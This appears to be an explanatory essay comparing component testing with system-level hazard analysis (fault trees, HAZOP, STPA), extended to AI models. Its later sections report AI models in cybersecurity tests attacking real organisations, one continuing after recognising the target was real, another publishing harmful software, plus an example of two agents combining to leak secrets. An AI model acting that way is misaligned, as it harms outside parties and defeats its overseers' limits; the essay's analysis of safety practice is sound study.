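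Nobody can find β by testing one channel, because β depends on what the channels share. Rushby treats random faults in two processors as independent only if the processors have separate power supplies and locations, and even then excludes causes such as intense radiation that could affect both. An assessor could approve each processor's failure rate without noticing that both processors are in the same compartment under the same water pipe.

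### Why software does not fit

Hardware often fails at random as it corrodes or wears out, so engineers can estimate failure rates from tests and operating records. Software does not wear out, and Habli and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to mistakes in the specification or design. Identical copies therefore tend to fail together, and β, the fraction of failures that copies share, can be close to 100 per cent, as on Ariane 5. Having two teams write separate programs may help with coding errors, but both teams could correctly implement the same bad requirement.

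A program's failure rate also depends on the inputs it receives. The overflow in the Ariane software was almost impossible on Ariane 4 and almost certain on Ariane 5, even though nobody had changed the code. A single failure rate for the software would have been wrong for at least one of the rockets.

Testing before release also cannot confirm very low failure rates. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 114,155 years to demonstrate a rate below one failure in a billion hours, which is a billion hours converted into years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate rates only as low as one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Some researchers have used operating records to claim rates below one in 10 million hours, but these records exist only once the software is in use.

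Many standards therefore prescribe how to develop software instead of requiring developers to demonstrate a failure rate. DO-178B, an aviation standard, states that meeting one of its software levels does not give the software a failure rate for use in the system's safety assessment. Habli and colleagues add that a good process does not necessarily produce a good program. They recommend arguing explicitly, from evidence about the actual software, that it performs each required safety function. This is sensible, but it does not provide the software failure rate needed to calculate the whole system's failure rate.

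Multiplying probabilities may still work in one case. Rushby, with Bev Littlewood, considers a complicated program with a very simple monitor, which can shut the program down if it violates a safety property. The monitor may be so simple that engineers have good reason to think it contains no errors. Suppose the main program fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most roughly one in 100,000. The multiplication is reasonable because a perfect monitor works whatever makes the main program fail.

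However, "perfect" means only that the monitor detects every violation of the property it was built to check. A perfect monitor that checked Mars Polar Lander's touchdown program against its software specification would not have kept the engines running.

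## What top-down analysis finds and what it misses

If hazards can arise from parts that work as intended, analysts who start from system hazards should find dangers that other analysts miss. Researchers can test this by having separate teams analyse the same system with different methods. Leveson (2026) writes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method. She considers the best to be Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant.

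### The fertiliser plant

HAZOP began with a group of engineers at ICI, Kletz's company, in the mid-1960s, according to Elhosary and Moselhi (2024). A team works through the design section by section, combining guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow and temperature. Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended. The team traces the deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences, and recommends an action if the existing protection seems inadequate. *Identifikasi Bahaya pada Unit Karbonasi dengan Metode Hazard and Operability (HAZOP)* applies the method to one unit of another fertiliser plant, where the dangers included overpressure, overheating and toxic releases.

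For the cooling water in Kletz's batch reactor, part of a HAZOP worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops | Reactor overheats | Shut off the catalyst when the water stops |
| Less flow | Computer freezes the controls after an alarm | Reactor overheats | Open the water valve before adding catalyst |
| More flow | Valve sticks open | Reaction slows down | None |
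| Reverse flow | Pressure rises downstream | Condenser loses cooling | Fit a valve that allows flow in one direction only |

The second row depends on somebody in the team knowing how the program responds to an alarm, which nobody in the real team did.

Before the fertiliser plant started operating, a HAZOP team analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide. The study's leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team recommended 436 actions, most of which concerned things such as interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and "no flow".

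A hydrogen fire later broke out. Whenever the methanator (a reactor that turns traces of carbon oxides into methane) shut down automatically, the design should have cut off the supply of seal gas, which prevents leaks around a rotating shaft. None of the 436 actions dealt with this cutoff.

A team of STPA specialists then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. Their questions were answered only from information that existed before the plant started up. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and was less familiar with the plant. According to Leveson, it still anticipated the causes of the fire and recommended the corrections made after it.

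Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team did less well with missing functions, unsafe logic in the automation, and operators' assumptions about the automation. It also gave too little attention to conflicting commands, for example when the same condition triggers an automatic shutdown and leads an operator to open a valve.

The difference in method is a plausible explanation. A HAZOP looks for deviations from the design. If the design never required the seal gas valve to close, a valve that stayed open was not a deviation. An STPA analyst asks whether leaving the valve open after the methanator shuts down could be dangerous, whatever the designers intended. A HAZOP team could ask this too, but its guidewords would not prompt it to.

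This is good evidence that an expert HAZOP can miss an important cause that a smaller STPA team finds, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. The study covers one plant, and the researchers applied STPA only after an accident that the HAZOP had failed to anticipate. A study that started with an accident STPA had missed might favour HAZOP. Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made in total, so it is hard to tell how many were unnecessary. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

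### Comparisons on other systems

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, fault trees and FMEA. They trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart and had them use the methods to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA and then fault trees. The students needed about the same time for FMEA and fault trees, but longer for STPA, so the researchers concluded that the two older methods seemed more efficient.

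Efficiency can be a misleading measure. Suppose one analyst finds 10 requirements in an hour and another finds 12 in an hour and a half. The first finds more per hour, but the second analyst's two extra requirements might be the ones that prevent an accident. On the other hand, a project with a fixed budget could give the first analyst another half hour to look for more. The experiment involved few people, none of them professional analysts, and the researchers planned to repeat it with experts in industry.

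In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA to a system that helps a car avoid collisions. In the first step, they identified 14 inadequate commands or events with moderate effort. They later compared these findings with an FMEA of the same system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

This is evidence against any claim that FMEA must miss most of what STPA finds. But the researchers had already published the STPA results, so they probably knew the system's hazards well when they compared the two methods. As with the sensors on the 737 MAX, an FMEA can reveal a lot if the people doing it understand the whole system. The study does not show what an engineer who knew only the radar or the brakes would have found.

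Several studies that favour STPA compared it with an existing analysis. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to TCAS, the on-board system that warns pilots of other aircraft. She judged the result more complete than a fault tree by the research organisation MITRE, which she described as first-rate. But she had invented STPA, and she chose TCAS partly because this fault tree already existed.

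Another study repeated a worked example from ARP 4761, the earlier edition of the aviation guidance that combines fault trees with FMEA. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, one participant called reusing a worked example a standard way to compare methods but warned against generalising too much from it. Textbook writers choose examples to teach a procedure, and may leave out problems that a real project team would look for. The participant still agreed that aviation needed better methods than those in its standards.

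*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, the type of assessment Boeing used to rate MCAS. It compares the methods on systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems, where STPA should have its greatest advantage, so it provides little evidence about mechanical equipment with few interactions.

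Leveson objects that many published comparisons are unfair to STPA because they match experienced HAZOP teams against people new to STPA, and that they often use very simple systems. Both objections are reasonable, and neither applies to the fertiliser study. But if STPA works well only when experts use it, a company considering it needs to know how long its engineers would take to become experts.

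### Whether analysts get consistent results

A method that finds many hazards is less useful if its results depend heavily on who uses it or when. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems. They measured reliability by whether the same analyst got similar results on different occasions, and validity by how well the results matched a reference analysis.

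A simple count of risks can't measure validity. Suppose experts have identified 20 risks in a system. One analyst lists 15 risks, of which 12 are on the experts' list. Another lists 40, of which 14 are on the experts' list.

| Analyst | Risks listed | Matches | Experts' risks missed | Not on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 40 | 14 | 6 | 26 |

The second analyst found slightly more of the risks the experts had identified, but also listed 26 others that somebody now has to investigate. In Hulme and colleagues' test, analysts using STPA listed the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

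One of the other methods was Net-HARMS, which traces how risks in one task affect other tasks. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using it did poorly, but that combining their analyses greatly improved the results. Specialists also reviewed risks counted as false alarms in the study and concluded that some might be real. The 26 extra risks in the table might therefore include a few that the experts had missed.

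Combining results works partly because each analyst may notice a risk that the others miss. If each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a particular risk, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of five notices it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. This would be a good reason to have several people do a top-down analysis separately before they meet. Adding analysts does not help with a risk that none of them could recognise.

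The evidence is similar for CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents with STAMP. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found no meaningful overall difference between CAST and two other methods in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. They also tested how well results from the three methods matched a reference analysis, and concluded in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that researchers still needed to show that such methods work.

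### Whether accidents become rarer

These studies measure how many requirements, risks or causes analysts find, and how consistently. None measures whether plants or aircraft have fewer accidents after their designers switch to STPA. Finding more causes should help, but only if the causes are real, the designers act on them, and the changes do not create new hazards.

It would be very difficult to measure STPA's effect on accidents directly. Suppose chemical plants have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and a better method would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 46,000 years of operation in each group. They could follow 2,000 plants, half using each method, for 46 years. Even then, the companies that chose STPA might already have been more careful than the others.

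Researchers could study near misses instead, which are more common. However, a company that looks harder for problems may report more near misses while becoming safer. Reports can also fall while safety gets worse. Leveson's *Safety-III* describes how, when organisations rewarded groups for having few incidents, people reported fewer but serious accidents increased.

She credits aviation's low accident rates to safety engineering of the whole system, including hazard analysis, cockpit design, regulation, incident reporting and investigation. This is a good argument for doing more than testing components. But much of the improvement came while aircraft manufacturers were using fault trees, FMEA and reliability targets for components, so aviation's safety record can't show that replacing those methods with STPA would reduce accidents further.

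The evidence on cost is also limited. Leveson says STPA cost less than standard methods in comparisons in other industries, especially once people had experience with it. The Stuttgart students, who had little experience, took longer with STPA. Leveson asks for more comparisons with HAZOP, including of cost and of how well analysts can use each method once trained.

### Perrow's normal accidents

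STPA starts with a list of losses and hazards. If a hazard is not on the list, the later steps may not reveal it, however well analysts carry them out. The faulty step on British trains, for example, matched none of the hazards in Thomas's door analysis.

Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He thought two properties make a system prone to accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unfamiliar ways that people cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to respond. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

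Leveson, Dulac and colleagues reply in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accident rates do not fit this theory. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft had very few accidents. He rated manufacturing low on both properties, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. He also admitted that he might have inferred some systems' complexity from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

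The accident rates are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that accidents are inevitable. If accidental nuclear detonations happened on average once a century, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of going 60 years without one. An accident can therefore be practically inevitable in the long run even if it has not happened yet. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that people can read the known near misses with nuclear weapons as evidence of either good luck or good protection.

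Leveson and colleagues' better reply to Perrow is that complexity and coupling depend on the design, and engineers can often change them. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how aircraft pass from one to another, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Engineers can also build nuclear power plants to designs other than the one Perrow knew best. But simpler and more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so companies will not always choose them. Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's basic point that more complex systems are harder to analyse and operate, but reject his conclusion that accidents are therefore inevitable in whole industries.

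### Preventing causes that nobody has predicted

Leveson's main reply to Perrow is that engineers can prevent an accident without predicting every possible cause. She and her colleagues concede that engineers usually can't predict every way an accident could happen in a complex system. But one measure can prevent a whole class of accidents.

Leveson gives the example of hospital patients, who may have separate tubes for medicine, oxygen and liquid food. Connecting the wrong two can kill. Designers could give each type of tube a connector that does not fit the others, so that a tired nurse, poor light or mixed-up labels could not cause a wrong connection.

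Suppose a plant has 10 hazards, each with 50 possible causes. Its analysts have identified nine of the hazards and 30 causes of each.

| Measures | Causes covered |
|---|---|
| One for each known cause | 270 of 500 |
| One for each known hazard, effective whatever the cause | 450 of 500 |

Starting from hazards lets the designers deal with 180 causes that nobody has thought of. But both approaches miss all 50 causes of the tenth hazard, because nobody identified that hazard. The reply therefore works only for missing causes of hazards that have been identified.

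The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant suggests another qualification to the reply. Nobody there predicted the reaction with the catalyst, and the plant's control system did not automatically stop the heating when pressure or temperature became unsafe. A system that did so might have prevented the explosion, because stopping the heating would not have required anyone to know why pressure or temperature was rising.

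The reactor did have pressure relief devices, which also work without anyone knowing why the pressure is rising, but Leveson reports that the pressure rose too fast for them. Engineers normally size a relief valve by working out the fastest rise that could reasonably occur. If a reaction that everyone considers impossible can raise the pressure faster, the valve may be too small. So even a protection that in principle works regardless of the cause can depend on someone having imagined the worst cause when choosing its size.

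### Relying on people to adapt

People can sometimes deal with dangers that no designer anticipated. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel makes this ability central to an approach he calls Safety-II. He contrasts it with Safety-I, which he says treats people mainly as a source of error and responds to things that have gone wrong. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right. Its supporters study how people adjust to changing conditions in everyday work, and regard these adjustments as necessary and useful.

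Relying on human operators' judgment is a natural response to an incomplete list of hazards. A pilot who notices an aircraft behaving strangely can try something else, even if no manual covers the problem.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson rejects Hollnagel's account of existing practice. She writes that engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen, and that they keep people in automated systems because people can handle unexpected events. She also argues that increasing what goes right does not necessarily reduce what goes wrong. For example, a chemical plant can increase its output and its pollution at the same time.

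Success doesn't prove that a practice is safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and gradual changes in how the operator worked led it to give a patient a massive overdose. People who skip a step without harm may conclude that the step was unnecessary, but they may only have been lucky.

Her most useful reply concerns what people need in order to adapt. Drawing on Rasmussen's work, she gives three conditions that the design must meet:

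- People must be able to tell that something has gone wrong.
- They must get accurate information about the state of the system early enough to act on it.
- They must have some means of intervening.

In 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the operators lost both their instruments and the power for equipment they needed. They were highly trained, but their ability to adapt could not make up for these losses. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the crew could switch off the electric trim, and did so without knowing about MCAS.

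People also need to know how their actions will affect the rest of the system. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing, because the aircraft can safely fly round again when there is little other traffic, as is usually the case. Leveson and colleagues report that at a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Each pilot may have acted sensibly on the information they had in the cockpit. Preventing the conflict required changes to the procedures or the runways, which no pilot could make alone.

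Leveson admits that designing a system so that people can handle unforeseen events "may not be possible in all cases", because designers cannot provide unlimited information or controls. They have to choose what to display and what to let people override, based partly on the hazards they know about. But general-purpose tools, such as a reliable pressure reading and a manual shutdown switch, can also help in many emergencies that no one has anticipated.

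She is less convincing when she dismisses the study of successful work. She argues that asking what did not go right is the same as asking what went wrong. That may be true after an accident, but before one, an observer can learn from watching ordinary work that appears to be going well. Someone who watched successful voyages of ferries like the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could have noticed that nobody was making sure the doors were shut. The observer would still have needed to know that open doors were dangerous, so this part of Safety-II works best together with a list of hazards.

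### How to find what is missing

Part of the objection holds, and it is important, though narrower than Perrow's theory. Top-down analysis can protect against many unknown causes of a known hazard, but it can't guarantee that the list of hazards is complete or that the analysts' beliefs about the physical process are true. FMEA and HAZOP can't guarantee this either, because somebody has to recognise that an effect is dangerous. The objection is therefore a reason to supplement the hazard list with other ways of searching, not to abandon it.

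Defining hazards broadly, such as "people can fall from the train", makes omissions less likely. Comparing lists from independent teams can also help to estimate how many hazards are missing, much as biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 18, with 12 appearing on both lists. The second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, the total would be about 30. The two teams have listed 26 different hazards, so about four would still be missing.

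A longer list also takes more work to act on. The space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, although some had backups. According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing the shuttle to fly before engineers had fully resolved a possible problem. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank during launch, but did not fully understand why, and every attempt to fix it had failed. In 2003 a piece of this foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts.

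The estimate from two teams also assumes that they do not share blind spots. Two teams drawn from the designers and operators at Moerdijk, who all thought the reaction impossible, would probably have agreed closely, so the estimate of what they had missed would have been low. The evidence against their belief came from other Shell plants, where the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents but special conditions had prevented an explosion.

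## Whether an AI model can be judged safe on its own

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. People rarely use a model by itself. A chatbot may combine a language model with instructions from the company that runs it, filters that block some requests and answers, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes other models. The model is then one component of a system that also includes the users and the staff who monitor it. Developers test models extensively before release, which again raises the question of whether a product is safe if its model passes.

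*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to safety. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Safety work on the most advanced general-purpose models is mostly "upstream". Researchers assess whether a model can evade human control or will produce harmful content, whatever people later use it for.

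### The case for judging the system

Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI most directly, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He objects that much AI safety research concentrates on a model's objective, data and parameters, and neglects how people use it. One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can correct some kinds of bias in its output. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next version.

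Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 60 per cent of the patrols and therefore has 60 per cent of the recorded crimes. If the police assign patrols using a model that predicts the records perfectly, they will send 60 per cent there again. The new records will match the prediction, so testing the model against them would reveal no error. Dobbe would draw the system boundary to include where the data come from and what the police do with the predictions.

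Another of his examples is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla using "Autopilot" hit a lorry crossing the highway. According to the NTSB findings that Dobbe quotes, the car's automation could not identify the lorry, and its designers had not intended it to. The design also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A test of the automation alone could have revealed that it missed crossing lorries, but how dangerous this was depended on the driver, because an attentive one might have braked. Dobbe suggests either making such lorries detectable or restricting the automation to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

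The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf distinguishes safety from "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) treats alignment as a requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system may cause even while meeting that requirement, as when a chemical plant reliably makes its product but pollutes the neighbourhood. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a plan by the company that makes the Claude models, includes under alignment the goal that models do not cause harm autonomously. But Khlaaf's practical point, that somebody still has to analyse a system's hazards however good the intentions behind it, does not depend on how alignment is defined.

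Khlaaf also thinks that assessing the risk of a general-purpose model requires specifying where people will use it. She borrows the concept of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it describes the conditions a system is designed for. It serves much the same purpose as the assumption in a contract. She lists 17 areas of application, from law to human health, and wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. With only three kinds of user and four ways of connecting the model to other equipment, 17 areas would give 204 combinations. A developer could hardly assess them all, so much of the work would fall to the companies that build products with the model.

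*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a related argument about misuse. An email that tricks someone into clicking a harmful link can look exactly like an ordinary work email. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input. To reliably refuse every such request, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of harmful websites, to be outside the model.

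A model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one, but refusing both is sometimes reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of people who have not consented as an exception to their argument, but later withdrew it because a model cannot know who has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because innocent users lose much less from this than they would from blocking all emails. They also accept that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

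### What hazard analysis found around the model

Two sets of case studies tried Leveson's method on real AI products. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) analysed a product that makes images from written descriptions. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied FMEA and STPA to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters, and an artist's use of the product. Each analysis of a stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours and required no detailed knowledge of the model.

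For the data stage, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The product might then fail to understand artists from those groups. The researchers knew of no earlier description of this problem. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might specify the filters too late for the product team to build them. Testing only the finished model might reveal the bad output, but would not show that the late specification caused it.

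The same researchers did both analyses, so the comparison between the methods is weak, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. The word-filter example is stronger evidence for looking beyond the model than for using STPA, because FMEA also exposed the problem once the researchers applied it to the data preparation.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then applied STPA to three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser for people with diabetes, and image generation for storyboards. The sepsis alert, which a team in the Netherlands was developing, estimates a baby's risk before doctors suspect an infection, and doctors decide how to respond. One hazard is that a doctor misunderstands the alert or trusts it too much, and misdiagnoses the baby. The researchers argue that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable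 and miss this hazard.

A small calculation supports them. Suppose the alert catches 75 of every 100 cases, doctors working without it catch 80, and the two miss cases independently:

| How doctors use the alert | Cases caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| They do not have it | 80 |
| They examine every baby as before and also act on alerts | 95 |
| They examine only the babies that the alert picks out | 75 |

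The model is the same in the last two rows, but it helps in one hospital and makes care worse in the other. An accuracy test would give 75 per cent in both. The model's role also depends on hospital rules. It gives doctors feedback if they may ignore its alert, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it.

Rismani and colleagues also describe a cause of accidents that they consider specific to AI, in which a model's abilities change faster than the safeguards around it. This can happen when developers retrain or update the model, or when people start using it for something new. Their study is limited because they did not commission a separate audit of the sepsis model to see what the audit would miss. A careful hospital might also have foreseen overtrust without STPA. They acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI and that the analysts' values affect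 the results. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

Trained models also create a difficulty for STPA. In its last step, analysts work out why a controller might give an unsafe command. With conventional software they can read the programmer's rules, but nobody wrote the rules inside a trained model. In Khlaaf's words, the design determines "how it learns, but not what it will learn". *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers that learn by trial and reward. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues extend the analysis to the training process and the model's layers. They tried their version on a car's automatic emergency brake, but wrote that it was still unclear how effective such extensions are in general.

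The same difficulty affects the requirements the analysis produces. Engineers can require a platform sensor to signal "not aligned" when it fails, and then build one that does, but they have no equally dependable way to make a model comply with a requirement never to attack a real company. Dobbe concludes that designers should expect models to fail and concentrate on measures that keep people safe when they do. That is sensible, but it makes knowledge of the model more important, because a designer who does not know how a model tends to fail cannot easily decide what those measures must withstand.

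### What travels with the model

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context of use. O'Keefe thinks general statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The strength of his position is that every product using a model gets the skills the model learned in training and much of its tendency to obey, deceive or give up. Testing these once spares a thousand companies from each having to test them.

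Some results of such tests also apply more widely than others. If a model lacks a skill needed to cause a certain kind of harm, even with the best tools testers can give it, it should also lack that skill in any deployment with similar or weaker tools. Such a result can therefore cover many systems at once, although it may no longer hold once somebody builds better tools or trains the model further. If the model does have the skill, whether a deployment is dangerous still depends on who can use the model, what it can access and what would stop it from causing harm.

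Some developers can assess little beyond the model itself. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it without filters or retrain it, and the company may never know what systems they build. It can only assess what the model could do in the worst plausible system, much as the designers of a chemical plant assume the worst wind conditions. Even this assessment of the model requires the developer to imagine many systems.

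Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In work published in 2024, they and others judged the added risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. A more capable model could change the answer, so their approach also requires testing each new model.

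The European Union's AI Act reflects both views. It distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, as Rismani and colleagues note, and places some duties on the developers of general-purpose models and others on those who supply or use particular systems. This gives the developer a reason to run the tests that only it can run, and the hospital a reason to consider how its own doctors use the system. The arrangement works only if the developer and the hospital share information. A hospital that does not know what kinds of cases an alert tends to miss is in the same position as the Ariane 5 engineers who did not know the velocity limit of their guidance software.

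### The test incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs.

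In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had deliberately left out the filters and monitoring that it adds to public versions.

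The three models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Runs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Its written reasoning identified the target as real, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its reasoning considered whether it was on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

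An inspector who examined only the test environment and compared the machines with the statement "no internet access" would have found the open connection. Closing it would have prevented all three incidents. This ordinary component check would have been enough, but the inspector would have needed to know that the environment was supposed to be sealed, because an internet connection is not a fault in every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access.

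Suppose an inspector had examined only the models, in properly sealed exercises where testers ask them to break into a target. No real company is within reach in these exercises, so the results could not have distinguished a model that would stop on reaching one from a model that would carry on with the attack.

In STAMP's terms, the AI models had a wrong process model, as the Mars lander's software probably did. Anthropic had told them something false about their surroundings, and on 30 July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). But the lander's software acted on the value it had stored, while Opus 4.7 recognised evidence that its target was real and kept attacking. Internet access was deliberate in the UK institute's test, so a badly configured environment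 cannot explain the unauthorised actions Mythos 5 took there.

Anthropic changed its account in a later assessment, writing that its checks before release had not revealed that "misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. A test like this can show how a model would act in a faulty system, but somebody has to think of the faulty system first, and Anthropic added this test after the accident.

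People also had too little feedback. The earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office also criticised Mythos 5 for reasoning its way past its own correct conclusion. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either.

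A sealed network, a clear statement of which targets were permitted, live monitoring, or a model that stopped sooner could each have prevented or limited the harm. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Sealing the network would have protected these three organisations however the models behaved. But it would not have changed how Opus 4.7 responded to a real target, and a later user might deliberately connect the same model to the internet. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models.

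### Several agents together

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools. Companies increasingly run several at once, and agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but cannot send anything outside, while another can send emails but cannot read the files. Neither can leak a secret by itself. But if the first saves its summaries in a shared folder and the second uses that folder to write to customers, a secret can reach a customer without either agent breaking a rule. Someone who checked each agent's permissions would approve both, and would find the problem only if they also knew about the folder.

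One of the July incidents involved a similar combination, although only one of the systems was an AI agent. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of programs, where it remained for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them was an automatic scanner at a security company, which routinely installs new programs to check whether they are harmful. By doing its normal job, the scanner gave the model a way into a company that the model had not been targeting. In its reasoning, the model treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise. Neither the scanner's owner nor Anthropic had planned for the scanner and the model to interact.

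STPA can represent an agent as a controller, but it describes relationships as commands and feedback, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. The diagram works well for a manager who instructs ten agents, but much less well for ten agents that exchange suggestions with none in charge, since any of the 45 pairs might influence each other. None of the three systems in the 2024 study was an agent of this kind. The researchers still expect the method to help, because showing where nobody has control also identifies a problem.

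### What developers check now

Anthropic's roadmap has separate goals for how its models behave, for preventing misuse through its products, and for protecting the models from theft. After the incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company announced changes to containment, monitoring and the models, and new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. These changes cover both the component and its surroundings, and the rules for testers address the interface where the misunderstanding arose.

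Giving each part a safeguard does not ensure that the safeguards are connected. Anthropic uses filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A test of the model would have measured how it answers dangerous questions, and a test of the filter would have measured how well it recognises them. To discover that the filter was off, someone had to trace a contractor's message from the keyboard to the model and back.
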